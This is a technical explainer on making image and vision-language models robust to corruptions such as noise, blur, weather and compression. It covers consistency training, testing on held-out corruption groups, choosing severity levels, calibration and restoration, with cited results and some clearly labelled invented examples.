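| Can answer | About as accurate as with the clean picture | Little to gain from consistency training, and contrast would do harm |
| Can answer | About as accurate as with no picture | Train for consistency |
| Cannot answer | About as accurate as with no picture | Treat the answer as a sample of the language prior |
| Cannot answer | Clearly more accurate than with no picture | Look for a trace that gives the answer away |

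The model's scores are the same in the second and third rows, but the two cases need opposite methods, so the scores aren't enough to choose between them.

A team can check without labels whether the corrupted picture influences the model at all. They keep the question the same and swap the picture for the corrupted version of a different one. If the model's probabilities barely change over many swaps, it is answering from the question. People still have to look at the pictures to judge whether the evidence needed to answer survives the corruption, but they don't need to know the correct answers.

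Whether consistency training is reasonable can depend on the question asked about an image. After a chart loses resolution, the tallest bar may still be obvious while the number printed above it is unreadable. Training the model to repeat its clean-image answer is then reasonable for a question about which bar is tallest, but for a question about the number, it would teach the model to state a value it can't read from the degraded image.

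## Choosing training corruptions and testing on ones left out

A consistency loss compares a model's outputs only on the corruptions a team chose for training, but a camera in use will produce others. The model's performance on an unseen corruption depends largely on whether that corruption affects its features in much the same way as one used in training. To measure this performance, the team has to test the model on corruptions left out of training.

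### Why the benefit may not reach other corruptions

Suppose a student $f$ matches a frozen teacher $g$ well on a training corruption $T$, and $U$ is a corruption that training didn't include. By the triangle inequality (a detour is never shorter than the direct route),

$$\lVert f(U(x))-g(x)\rVert\le\lVert f(U(x))-f(T(x))\rVert+\lVert f(T(x))-g(x)\rVert.$$

Training lowers the last term. The term before it is the distance between the student's outputs on two copies of an image, one damaged by $U$ and the other by a training corruption, and the loss does not include this distance. If training brings the last term down to 0.1 and the two outputs are 0.2 apart, the student's output on $U$ is at most 0.3 from its target. If they are 5 apart, the inequality guarantees almost nothing, although the student may still do well. The inequality holds for every training corruption, so the one that gives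 the student's output closest to its output on $U$ matters most.

Corruptions that look alike to a person may affect a network differently. Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, while uniform noise shifts every pixel by a random amount. A network could handle salt-and-pepper noise by ignoring isolated extreme pixels, but that wouldn't help with uniform noise.

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained ResNet-50-type networks from scratch, with labels, to sort photographs into 16 categories such as dog, car and chair, so guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. Networks trained on a single distortion beat human observers on it by a large margin, though the people saw each picture for only 200 milliseconds. On other distortions, the same training helped slightly in a few cases and did harm in others. A network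 trained on salt-and-pepper noise scored no better than guessing on uniform noise, and training on uniform noise helped just as little with salt-and-pepper noise.

Adding more distortions didn't solve the problem. Geirhos and colleagues trained two more networks on everything in their set except one of the two types of noise. Both became accurate on all eight kinds of image they were trained on but scored only 11% to 14% on the missing noise. A network trained on that noise scored above 70%.

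These networks learned from labels, without a consistency loss, on about a fifth of ImageNet, so the exact figures are mainly of historical interest. But the weakness also appeared in label-free training. The student that Ravula and colleagues trained on blur and noise did worse on most other corruptions than a network fine-tuned only on clean images. People handled nearly all the distortions that Geirhos and colleagues tested better than ordinary networks did, which suggests that broader robustness is possible in principle.

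### Measuring how similar two corruptions are

Researchers usually leave out of training any alteration that shares a name with one of the benchmark's corruptions. AugMix, for example, leaves out blur and noise. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, showed that this isn't enough. They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 with one type of alteration at a time, overlaying several altered copies of each image as AugMix does, and tested them on motion blur. Geometric alterations helped a lot, while colour changes didn't help at all. This is probably because several slightly shifted copies of a picture, when overlaid, look like a blurred picture.

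To measure such similarities, they represent an alteration $t$ by the average change it causes in a classifier's features:

$$\phi(t)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[h(t(x))-h(x)\big].$$

Here $h(x)$ is the last hidden layer of a classifier that has had only ordinary training. The minimal sample distance, or MSD, between a training scheme and a corruption is then

$$d_{\text{MSD}}=\min_{a\in A}\big\lVert\phi(a)-\mathbb{E}_c[\phi(c)]\big\rVert,$$

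where $A$ is a random sample of alterations from the scheme (100,000 in their tests) and $c$ is a random instance of the corruption.

Taking the minimum makes a large difference. In an invented example with two features, the test corruption lies at (0, 10), and the training scheme consists of 99 alterations at (10, 0) and one at (0, 9). The average alteration is 14 units from the corruption, but the nearest is 1 unit away, so the MSD is 1.

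In real networks, the error on a corruption was more closely related to the nearest training alteration than to the average one. When Mintun and colleagues trained on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise and tested on impulse noise, the error stayed low until the mixture contained almost no impulse noise.

They then trained a classifier on each of the 512 possible combinations of nine basic operations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the rank correlation between MSD and error was above 0.6, where 1 would mean that the combinations ranked in the same order on both. It was 0.90 for impulse noise but only 0.35 for pixelation, 0.33 for JPEG compression and 0.27 for brightness, so a small MSD is weak evidence that training will help with those three. Mintun and colleagues suggest that brightness varies too much from image to image for an average to represent it well.

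### A benchmark of dissimilar corruptions

If similarity explains much of the success on ImageNet-C, methods that do well there should lose part of their advantage on corruptions that look different. To test this, Mintun and colleagues built a second benchmark, ImageNet-C-bar (originally written with a bar over the C). They wrote 30 new corruptions, including warps, colour distortions and patterned noise, and kept the ten furthest from ImageNet-C in the feature space. They chose the severities so that an ordinary network would make about as many errors as on ImageNet-C, and fixed the selection before looking at any robustness method's results.

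The table shows the error rates of ResNet-50 networks. "Advantage" is the reduction in error compared with ordinary training.

| Training | Error on ImageNet-C (%) | Error on ImageNet-C-bar (%) | Advantage on ImageNet-C | Advantage on ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
| AutoAugment (learned combinations of operations) | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized-ImageNet (textures from paintings) | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
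| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| ANT (noise learned to cause errors) | 48.8 | 53.9 | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment (images distorted by another network) | 46.6 | 51.0 | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix perform almost equally well on ImageNet-C, but on the new corruptions in ImageNet-C-bar, Patch Gaussian keeps only an eighth of its advantage while AugMix keeps about 60%. AugMix alters images in much more varied ways than Patch Gaussian, which adds one kind of damage. The new corruptions aren't simply harder, since five networks that don't rely mainly on augmentation had errors between 3.4 points lower and 1.1 points higher on ImageNet-C-bar than on ImageNet-C.

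AugMix's results on individual corruptions are less encouraging than its average. Nearly half of its total gain over the ten corruptions came from "blue noise sample", which scatters dark pixels over the image and on which its error fell from 68.6% to 43.2%. Mintun and colleagues concede that this corruption resembles impulse noise, so it may be among the ten because of a flaw in their distance measure. AugMix made almost no difference on "sparkles" and "inverse sparkles", and was slightly worse than ordinary training on brown noise and plasma noise. Even combining it with DeepAugment reduced the error on inverse sparkles only from 76.7% to 74.3%, although the combination reduced the error on single-frequency noise from 79.0% to 48.0%.

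Newer methods can show the same pattern. *Suppress and Diversify* keeps the half of the filters near a network's input whose output changes least under corruption, and replaces the rest with flipped or rearranged copies of the ones it keeps. Adding this method to AugMix lowered mCE from 72.8 to 68.1 on ImageNet-C but raised it from 74.8 to 75.4 on ImageNet-C-bar. With three other training recipes, mCE improved by 2.6 to 3.6 points on ImageNet-C but changed by at most 0.3 points on ImageNet-C-bar. A ConvNeXt network with a modern training recipe, however, improved by about 3 points on both.

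The paper also averages mCE over four benchmarks, and for AugMix that average improved from 74.4 to 71.9. But two of the four, ImageNet-C and ImageNetV2-C, apply the same 15 corruptions to different photographs. Half of the average therefore measures resistance to those 15, and the average doesn't show the slight decline on ImageNet-C-bar.

### Why a broad mixture is still worthwhile

Covering many kinds of corruption would be impractical if a model needed to see each one often. Mintun and colleagues found that it doesn't. They drew 100,000 AugMix alterations, ranked them by their distance from the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, and trained classifiers on small subsets, without the consistency loss:

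- About 1,000 alterations chosen at random worked as well as the full method, which normally generates around 5 million different ones.
- About 100 of the closest alterations were enough to beat the full method, but only by about one percentage point, even though every training image then had an alteration close to the test.
- Training on the most distant alterations lowered accuracy by around 5 points.

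Having no similar alteration in training therefore hurt performance much more than having one that appeared rarely. A team can add a new family of corruptions to the mixture and expect to lose little performance on the old ones. A broader mixture makes it more likely that something in training is close to an unseen corruption, but it doesn't guarantee success. The networks that Geirhos and colleagues trained on eight kinds of image still failed on the noise left out of training.

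These experiments used labels. A consistency loss may need more or fewer examples of a rare corruption, so a team should check its model's accuracy on the rarest corruptions in its training mixture.

### Do simulated corruptions predict real ones?

All the corruptions above come from software. Researchers have disputed since at least 2020 whether success on them carries over to real fog or a real shaking camera. That year, Taori and colleagues argued that data augmentation does little to make models robust to natural changes, based partly on results from ImageNetV2, a newly collected set of test photographs for the same classes as ImageNet.

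In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks and colleagues concluded the opposite, that ImageNet-C is a controlled stand-in for real-world corruption. Every type of method they tried that helped on ImageNet-C, including larger networks, more pretraining and varied augmentation, also helped on their naturally blurry photographs. DeepAugment combined with AugMix had the lowest error on both.

Their other tests had less positive results. An ordinary network trained on Google StreetView photographs of North American shopfronts was wrong on 27.2% of new ones, 28.6% when an older camera took the pictures and 56.7% when the shops were in France. AugMix reduced the error in France only to 55.4%. In a test with clothes, AugMix raised the average score under changes such as size and viewpoint from 55.1 to 57.3. But it raised the score without those changes slightly more, from 77.6 to 80.4, so the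 gap didn't shrink.

French shopfronts differ in architecture and design. These differences aren't corruption in the sense used here, so consistency between clean and corrupted views gives no reason to expect an improvement. The same applies to much of the variation in ImageNetV2, which means the two sides were partly measuring different things. Mintun and colleagues similarly suggest that gains carry over when the real change resembles the simulated one and probably don't otherwise, though they didn't test this on real corruptions. The blurry photographs are good evidence about blur, but applying the conclusion to snow, fog and low light relies on analogy.

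*Suppress and Diversify* gives a more recent comparison of networks that divide street scenes into regions such as road and car. It tests them on Cityscapes-C, which has simulated corruptions, and ACDC, which has real scenes at night and in fog, rain and snow. The table shows how many percentage points the method added to each network's average overlap with the correct regions.

| Network | Gain on simulated corruptions | Gain on real conditions |
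|---|---|---|
| DeepLabV3+ | 3.0 | 0.1 |
| PSPNet | 3.5 | 1.6 |
| Mask2Former | 6.3 | −0.2 |
| CCNet | 4.0 | −0.3 |
| DANet | 4.0 | 0.1 |
| GCNet | 3.5 | 3.8 |

The network with the largest gain on simulated corruptions got slightly worse on real conditions. Results in fog improved for five networks and stayed the same for the sixth, but results at night, in rain and in snow each got worse for two of the six. The comparison isn't exact, because the simulated set also includes noise, blur and compression. Still, a team that expects rain or darkness needs real test images of those conditions, even if it can only collect a few hundred.

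### Grouping corruptions by cause

To leave out a whole kind of corruption, a team first has to decide what counts as a kind. ImageNet-C's four categories (noise, blur, weather and digital) mix appearance with origin. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, separate the two. They describe each corruption by its main visible effect, such as blur, noise or a colour shift, and by the stage at which it arises:

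| Stage | Typical causes |
|---|---|
| Environment | Fog, rain, poor visibility |
| Sensor and optics | Sensor noise, a lens out of focus |
| Processing and compression | Colour errors, smoothing by the camera's software, JPEG |
| Transfer and system | Faults on the circuit board or in transmission |

Classifying corruptions by both cause and effect gives 12 groups. The label "blur" alone isn't enough, because different causes blur an image differently. A badly focused lens blurs objects according to their distance, movement blurs them in the direction of motion, and the camera's noise reduction often smooths the whole picture evenly. A model that handles a benchmark's "Gaussian blur" may still fail on a moving object.

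Becker and colleagues tested object detectors on 5,000 images with 59 corruptions from three sources. The 16 that imitate camera and system failures caused some abrupt drops in performance that the usual benchmark corruptions don't represent well. The same severity number can also mean very different amounts of damage in two software packages.

The study covers only object detection and includes no experiment that trains on some groups of corruptions and tests on others. It therefore doesn't show that training on one corruption improves robustness only to others with the same cause. Mintun and colleagues' findings suggest that robustness instead carries over to corruptions that are similar in the model's features, even if their causes differ. Causes are most useful for listing corruptions, because going through the stages one by one makes it harder to forget one. The feature distance can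 then show whether a group left out of training really differs from the groups left in.

### Choosing corruptions for a particular use

Which image alterations matter depends on how a model will be used. Rain, for example, matters for a car but not for an X-ray machine. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (Koddenbrock, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) presents DeepBench, a program that automates the choice of alterations for testing. It gives a language model, GPT-4o by default, a description of the intended use and a list of 16 alterations, and prompts it to pick the relevant ones and explain why. The researchers ran this ten times for each of six uses and kept the alterations that most runs selected.

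To check the choices, they wrote down beforehand which ones were obviously right or wrong. Some of their entries were:

| Alteration | Should always appear for | Should never appear for |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness, contrast, Gaussian noise | All six uses | – |
| Clouds | Satellite images | Medical images, manufacturing, faces |
| Rain | Driving | Medical images, manufacturing |
| Shadow | Driving | Medical images |
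| Motion blur | Driving, satellite images, faces | – |
| Upside-down flip | – | Driving, faces |

GPT-4o followed all of these rules, but they are easy to follow because they cover only clear cases. Agreement between repeated runs shows that the choices are stable, not that they are complete. The larger limitation is that the model can only choose from a fixed list, which omits compression and transmission faults however likely they are. A team could use such a program to get a first draft, but the people who run and repair the cameras will know about faults that aren't on any standard list.

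Which model looks best depends on the application. Koddenbrock and colleagues compared versions of CLIP by mean corruption error (mCE), where lower is better, with a large version, ViT-L/14, as the reference at 1.00. The smaller ViT-B/32 scored 0.84 on driving but 1.40 on satellite images, a difference that a single general benchmark would have hidden.

DeepBench also reports the flip rate, the share of corrupted copies on which a model's answer differs from its answer on the original. Measuring it requires no labels. Higher flip rates went with lower accuracy, with correlations between −0.75 and −1.00 across the models and uses tested. The flip rate is less reliable for comparing models. On driving images, for example, SigLIP, another model that matches images to text, had a flip rate 12% lower than CLIP's but an mCE 9% higher.

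### A procedure for holding out whole groups

Mintun and colleagues compare training corruptions to a training set and test corruptions to a test set. Both sets are tiny, with about ten basic operations for training and 15 corruptions for testing. They recommend splitting the corruption types into validation and test sets that differ from each other. ImageNet-C's extra validation corruptions are too similar to the 15 test corruptions for this. The following procedure combines that advice with grouping by cause.

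1. List what can damage an image in use, stage by stage, from the scene to the lens, the sensor, the camera's software, compression and transmission. Note which causes have no good simulation and collect real examples of those.
2. Put every available corruption into one group by cause. Near-duplicates, such as two kinds of sensor noise, must go into the same group.
3. Assign whole groups to training, validation or testing. The validation groups guide the choice of settings, and the test groups stay unused until the end.
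4. Compute $\phi(t)$ for every corruption with the frozen teacher on a few hundred unlabelled images. If a test corruption lies very close to a training one, success on it shows only that the model handles similar damage.
5. Train on a broad mixture from the training groups. Keep the original model for comparison, along with a second one trained on the same corrupted images without the consistency loss if labels allow.
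6. Report accuracy before and after training for clean images, for each group and for the worst corruption in each group.
7. If there is enough computing power, repeat the training with different groups left out. With four groups, this takes four runs.

Step 6 needs labelled test images, since agreement with the teacher doesn't measure accuracy. Each held-out group of corruptions is left out only of this training step, because the encoder's pretraining data may have included similar corruptions.

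Training a final model on every group after the test is often sensible, because corruptions the team expects in use belong in training. But the earlier results came from a different model, and no unseen group remains to test the new one. The team can avoid this by permanently keeping one group out of training.

### An invented example

A company uses cameras to identify vehicles at a gate. It trains its classifier to give consistent predictions under weather, sensor noise and compression, and leaves out lens blur and transmission faults (missing or displaced strips of the picture). Each group has 500 labelled test images. All the figures are invented.

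| Group | Used in training | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | Yes | 62 | 81 | +19 |
| Sensor noise | Yes | 55 | 80 | +25 |
| Compression | Yes | 70 | 84 | +14 |
| Lens blur | No | 60 | 74 | +14 |
| Transmission faults | No | 58 | 41 | −17 |
| Average of all five | – | 61 | 72 | +11 |

The overall average rises by 11 points, but this hides a large loss on one of the two held-out groups. Averaging only those two groups hides it too, because one gained 14 points and the other lost 17, so their average falls only from 59% to 57.5%. With 500 images, the margin of error for each accuracy is about 4 points, so a loss of 17 is very unlikely to be chance.

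The average also weights all five kinds of damage equally, as if they were equally common. If a loose cable at one gate raises transmission faults to half of all damaged images, and the other four kinds share the rest equally, accuracy on damaged images only goes from 59.9% to 60.4%, so almost the whole gain disappears.

The team's next step is to measure the feature distances. Fog softens edges much as a bad lens does, so results on lens blur may have improved because it is close to the weather group, while no training corruption resembles missing strips. If the distances confirm this, the team can add simulated transmission faults to training. It will then need another group it hasn't yet looked at to test how the new model handles unforeseen damage.

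## Setting the severity and finding where information runs out

Training corruptions also have to be set to the right severity. Corruptions that are too mild barely change the student's answers, so the loss is small and the student learns little from it. If they are too severe, the corrupted view no longer contains the information the student needs to reproduce the clean answer, and no amount of training can remove the whole loss.

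### When two images become indistinguishable

If heavy blur turns several different photographs into exactly the same brown smudge, the student gives one output for all of them and can't match all the teacher's targets.

Let $w_i$ be the share of photographs of kind $i$ among those that become this smudge, and $u_i$ the teacher's embedding of them. If the student's output is $v$, its average squared error is

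$$\sum_i w_i\lVert v-u_i\rVert^2=\lVert v-\bar u\rVert^2+\sum_i w_i\lVert u_i-\bar u\rVert^2,\qquad \bar u=\sum_i w_iu_i.$$

The student affects only the first term on the right, which is zero when $v=\bar u$. Its best output is therefore the average embedding, and more training does not reduce the second term. The average may not resemble the embedding of any real photograph.

Forward KL divergence splits in the same way. If $q_i$ are the teacher's probabilities, $\bar q$ is their weighted average and $p$ is the student's output, then

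$$\sum_i w_iD_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_i\|p)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar q\|p)+\Big[H(\bar q)-\sum_i w_iH(q_i)\Big],$$

where $H(q)=-\sum_c q_c\ln q_c$ is the entropy, which is larger when the probabilities are more spread out. The best output is now the average probability, and the part in square brackets remains.

In an invented example, 70% of the photographs behind the smudge look like foxes, and the teacher gives them the probabilities fox 0.9 and dog 0.1. The other 30% look like dogs and get fox 0.1 and dog 0.9. The average fox probability is $0.7\times0.9+0.3\times0.1=0.66$. The average has an entropy of 0.641 nats and each target has an entropy of 0.325 nats, so the remaining loss is the difference, about 0.32 nats.

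Under reverse KL, the best output is instead proportional to the weighted geometric mean $\prod_i q_i^{w_i}$. Here the ratio of fox to dog is $9^{0.7}\times9^{-0.3}\approx2.41$, so the fox probability is about 0.71.

The difference matters if other software uses the student's probabilities as a measure of confidence. If the teacher is well calibrated, meaning that answers it gives a probability of 0.9 are right 90% of the time, then 66% of the photographs behind the smudge really show foxes. Forward KL gives exactly this figure, and reverse KL overstates it. The gap widens when the teacher is more confident. With targets of 0.99 and 0.01, forward KL gives 0.70 and reverse KL gives 0.86.

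In this example, the corruption also lowers the best possible accuracy. The teacher is right on 90% of the clean photographs, but a student that sees only the smudge can be right on at most 66%, by answering "fox" every time.

Real corruptions rarely make two photographs identical. More often, several originals could have produced the same view, some more likely than others. The formulas still hold if $w_i$ is the probability of original $i$ given the view. Corrupting the view further cannot reduce the remaining loss, because it adds no information about the original.

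In practice, the loss levels off above zero. This can happen because information has run out, but a network that is too small or a poor learning rate has the same effect. The student's average loss on new images is therefore only an upper limit on the loss that no student could remove.

### How a trainable target hides the problem

The remaining loss depends on how much the teacher's targets differ from one another. If training can also change the targets, it can reduce this loss by making the clean outputs more alike. The next table continues the example, with the best possible student in each row.

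| Fox probability on fox-like photographs | Fox probability on dog-like photographs | Remaining loss (nats) | Accuracy on clean photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 90 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 90 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 90 |
| 0.66 | 0.66 | 0 | 66 |

The loss falls almost to zero before the model's prediction on any clean image changes. A small further shift then makes the model label every dog a fox. This partial collapse merges only the classes that the corruption makes hard to tell apart, so a histogram of predictions over a thousand classes may look normal.

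Entropy on clean images gives an earlier warning and needs no labels. Over the first three rows, it rises from 0.33 to 0.50 to 0.67 nats. A frozen teacher prevents the drift, but a stop-gradient in a single network does not always prevent it.

### How the gain changes with severity

If information runs out gradually, a robustness method should help most at intermediate severities, where the model makes many errors but the image still contains the information it needs. The most detailed results come from robot control, where *StableVLA* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The paper's own model uses a redesigned adapter between the image encoder and the language model, meant to suppress noisy features, rather than consistency training. It was trained without the test corruptions.

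The table compares StableVLA with VLA-Adapter, the model it modifies, on the part of the LIBERO simulator that tests handling different objects. Each figure is the success rate over 500 attempts at severity 3, 4 or 5. On clean images, VLA-Adapter succeeded 96.8% of the time and StableVLA 98.8%.

| Corruption | VLA-Adapter, levels 3 / 4 / 5 | StableVLA, levels 3 / 4 / 5 | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
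| JPEG compression | 98.4 / 98.8 / 98.8 | 98.6 / 98.8 / 97.4 | 0.2 / 0.0 / −1.4 |
| Gaussian noise | 97.2 / 53.8 / 0.0 | 95.4 / 85.0 / 64.8 | −1.8 / 31.2 / 64.8 |
| Fog | 63.4 / 11.8 / 0.2 | 99.8 / 99.6 / 94.8 | 36.4 / 87.8 / 94.6 |
| Snow | 63.0 / 7.6 / 59.2 | 97.4 / 92.2 / 95.4 | 34.4 / 84.6 / 36.2 |
| Gaussian blur | 28.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 84.4 / 45.4 / 2.4 | 56.4 / 45.4 / 2.4 |
| Average of all 18 types | 71.0 / 44.1 / 29.3 | 92.4 / 83.6 / 70.2 | 21.4 / 39.5 / 40.9 |

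The average lead grows with severity, but for blur it shrinks almost to nothing because both models fail. The severity levels are a poor measure of damage. Level 5 is nearly harmless for JPEG compression but disastrous for blur, and both models did worse on snow at level 4 than at level 5.

Level-5 blur leaves some of the information the robot needs. A variant of StableVLA that normalizes the adapter's weights differently succeeded in 20.2% of attempts under this blur, although it did worse overall. The failure of one model, or even of several, therefore doesn't show that the information is gone.

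The amount of information a model needs also depends on the task. *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* trains vision-language models by corrupting image tokens inside the model instead of the picture. By default, the method mixes a little noise into 10% of the tokens and masks another 2%. Alongside its usual training on questions with known answers, the model learns to use one of its middle layers to recover the clean features that a frozen encoder produces for those tokens. The table gives scores for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with ordinary training first and latent denoising second.

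| Benchmark | Clean images | Blur at severity 5 | Gain, clean / blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPE (is an object present?) | 87.2 → 88.1 | 75.7 → 79.0 | 0.9 / 3.3 |
| GQA (objects and their relations) | 60.2 → 64.6 | 51.1 → 57.9 | 4.4 / 6.8 |
| TextVQA (text in photographs) | 81.8 → 83.7 | 33.9 → 35.9 | 1.9 / 2.0 |
| OCRBench (reading text) | 82.3 → 84.2 | 19.9 → 22.3 | 1.9 / 2.4 |
| ChartQA (charts) | 83.0 → 85.4 | 22.7 → 24.6 | 2.4 / 1.9 |

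Blur lowered the ordinary model's score by 11.5 points on POPE and by 60.3 on ChartQA. Latent denoising helped more under blur than on clean images for the two object benchmarks, but its gains on text and charts hardly changed. This is consistent with the blur having erased most of the text, although a better model might still read some of it.

Across all 11 benchmarks and four families of corruption, the gain was usually larger at severity 5 than on clean images. With an older model, LLaVA-1.5, the gain on MMStar, a test of general visual reasoning, rose from 3.1 points to 5.8 under noise. The model never trained on corrupted images in this stage, so the results also suggest robustness to unseen corruptions.

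### Matching a mildly corrupted view

One way to avoid an impossible target is to take the target from a view that has also lost some information. *ByteAction* does this for a model that recognises human actions from the bytes of an image file without decoding them into a picture. Its training program makes two damaged copies of the file, a mild one with up to about 6% of the bytes damaged and a severe one with between 6% and 25%. The consistency loss is the average of the forward and reverse KL divergences between the predictions for the two copies. Both copies also have a loss computed from labels, which prevents collapse.

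If the program makes the severe view by damaging the mild one further, the loss is forward KL, and the mild-view predictions are the correct averages, then the ideal student is the same as with a clean target, because averaging in two steps gives the same result as averaging once. The loss that remains is no larger than with a clean target. This argument applies only loosely to *ByteAction*, because it draws the two kinds of damage independently and its mild-view predictions change during training and contain errors.

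The next table gives accuracy on Stanford40, a collection of photographs of 40 actions. ByteFormer is the same kind of network trained without damaged files.

| Bytes damaged | ByteFormer (%) | ByteAction (%) | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3 | 62.0 | 0.7 |
| 12% | 53.4 | 59.3 | 5.9 |
| 30% | 25.6 | 50.6 | 25.0 |
| 42% | 12.5 | 41.7 | 29.2 |
| 56% | 5.9 | 26.8 | 20.8 |

The last three rows lie beyond the training range, so the benefit extends to harsher damage of the same kind. The lead again grows and then shrinks. Some of the lead must come from training with labels on damaged files, because ByteFormer wasn't trained that way.

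If people can't recognise an image, the information may be gone, but the byte results show that this isn't always so. With 12% of the bytes damaged, standard software could open only about 1% of the files, so there was usually no picture to look at. ByteAction still classified 59.3% of the files correctly.

### Lowering the model's confidence

When the evidence really is missing, a good model should become less certain. Cui, Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning*, train vision-language models to do this. The model states a confidence between 0 and 1 with each answer. If $c_0$ is its confidence with the clean picture and $c_s$ its confidence with a copy corrupted at severity $s$, the penalty is

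$$\max\big(0,\;c_s-c_0+m+\alpha s\big).$$

The constants $m$ and $\alpha$ set how far confidence should fall. With invented values of $m=0.05$, $\alpha=0.1$ and $s=0.4$, the required drop is 0.09. A model whose confidence falls from 0.90 to 0.88 gets a penalty of 0.07, and one whose confidence falls from 0.90 to 0.80 gets none.

This penalty needs pairs of clean and corrupted pictures but not the correct answers. The rest of the method needs those answers because it rewards the model for answering correctly and uses a ranking loss to train it to state more confidence in its correct answers to a question than in its wrong ones.

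The penalty requires confidence to drop even when the corruption leaves the answer obvious, and a model can satisfy it by raising its confidence on clean pictures. Forward KL with a frozen teacher avoids both problems in principle, because the output that minimizes it becomes less certain only when the possible original pictures have different answers.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on six sets of multiple-choice questions. Calibration error is in percentage points and uses the model's stated confidence. "Severe" covers the top three of five severity levels.

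| Training | Accuracy, clean / severe (%) | Calibration error, clean / severe |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for correct answers | 63.0 / 61.8 | 32.3 / 34.0 |
| With the corruption penalty | 62.3 / 61.2 | 29.9 / 31.4 |
| With the ranking loss | 66.0 / 64.8 | 33.3 / 35.0 |
| With both | 64.3 / 62.4 | 27.0 / 29.4 |

The corruption penalty reduced calibration error by almost the same amount on clean and severely corrupted pictures, so it may have lowered confidence across all pictures rather than in response to corruption. Even with both losses, calibration error was still 27 to 29 points.

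The test is also a weak measure of how models handle missing evidence, because severe corruption lowered the first model's accuracy by only 1.2 points. Either most of the pictures stayed readable or the model could answer many questions without them.

For both the 3-billion and the 7-billion Qwen models, the ranking loss raised accuracy by exactly 3.0 points and calibration error by exactly 1.0 point in every severity band. Separate training runs would be very unlikely to produce such identical changes, so the results need replication.

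### Restoring the picture first

A model can also try to repair the picture before answering. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Robust-U1*, start with BAGEL, a model that can both interpret and generate images, and train it in three stages:

1. The model learns to generate the clean image from the corrupted one, using pairs from ImageNet-C.
2. Reinforcement learning rewards restorations that resemble the clean original. One reward is SSIM, which compares brightness, contrast and structure patch by patch. The other is the similarity of the two images' CLIP embeddings.
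3. The model learns to answer questions from the corrupted and restored pictures together, using written chains of reasoning that end in known answers.

The first two training stages need the clean original of every corrupted picture. Once trained, the model needs only the corrupted picture, but neither reward can then be used to check whether the restoration is right. Tang and colleagues report that Robust-U1 beat other robust models at every intensity on R-Bench, a benchmark of real-world corruptions. ImageNet-C can't be used to test this model on unseen corruptions, because the first stage trains on the corruptions in ImageNet-C.

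Restoration can help when the information is present in a form the model handles badly, and it can draw on what the generator has learned about typical images. It can't determine which photograph produced the smudge. A generator that always draws the most likely animal would draw a fox and match the original animal 70% of the time. One that draws foxes and dogs in the right proportions would match it $0.7^2+0.3^2=58\%$ of the time. Both results look sharp, and a model that treats either as a real photograph would report a confidence of 0.9 where 0.66 is justified.

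Restoring the same picture several times with different random noise is a partial check that needs no labels. If a number plate comes out differently each time, the generator is making up the digits. Identical results are less informative, since the generator may make the same guess every time.

| Method | Clean images needed in training | Human or checkable answers needed in training |
|---|---|---|
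| Consistency with a frozen teacher | Yes | No |
| Latent denoising | Yes | Yes, for the language loss |
| ByteAction | Intact files, to make both damaged copies | Class labels |
| Ranking-Aware Calibration | Yes, paired with corrupted copies | Yes |
| Robust-U1 | Yes, paired with corrupted copies | Yes, with chains of reasoning |

### Choosing the training range

The lower end of the severity range is easy to find without labels. A team can raise the severity of each corruption until the model's answers start to differ from its answers on the clean images, since training has little to correct below that point.

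Images at the upper end of the severity range can harm training. In the fox example, the best student under forward KL assigns fox a probability of 0.66. Each fox-like photograph still pushes the fox score up by 0.24, and each dog-like one pushes it down by 0.56. The pushes cancel out over many images but not in a small batch, so they add noise to every update without teaching the student anything.

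Moderate severity has mostly worked best. Cui and colleagues trained five versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, each at one severity level on a scale from 0 to 1. The version trained at 0.2 had the highest accuracy, and its calibration error was lower at every test severity than that of the versions trained at 0.6 or above. For their main experiments, they set half of the corrupted images to 0.2, 40% to 0.4 and 10% to 0.6. In latent denoising, the best noise setting was 0.15, and both 0.07 and 0.30 gave worse results.

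Training on heavy corruption can still be right if the model will face it in use. Alexis and colleagues tested each student on the same type and severity of corruption it had trained on, and under heavy noise and blur their students were more accurate than the other methods they compared. But these students were specialists with a frozen teacher, so the results don't show that one general model should train on equally severe images.

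A reasonable approach is to start with mostly mild and moderate damage, then raise the maximum severity in steps, comparing accuracy at every severity on labelled validation images after each step. If the harsher images no longer improve accuracy at the new level, or they lower it at milder ones, the previous range was better. Each corruption needs its own range, because a level that is harmless for one can make images unusable with another. Tasks that depend on fine detail, such as reading text, need a lower maximum severity than tasks that depend on large shapes.

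### Deciding when the model should abstain

A model can keep answering beyond its training range, but at some point it should abstain and pass the image to a person. That point depends on how bad a mistake is compared with a manual check. If a wrong answer is five times as bad as a manual check, the model should answer only when its chance of being wrong is below 20%, so it should be at least 80% confident.

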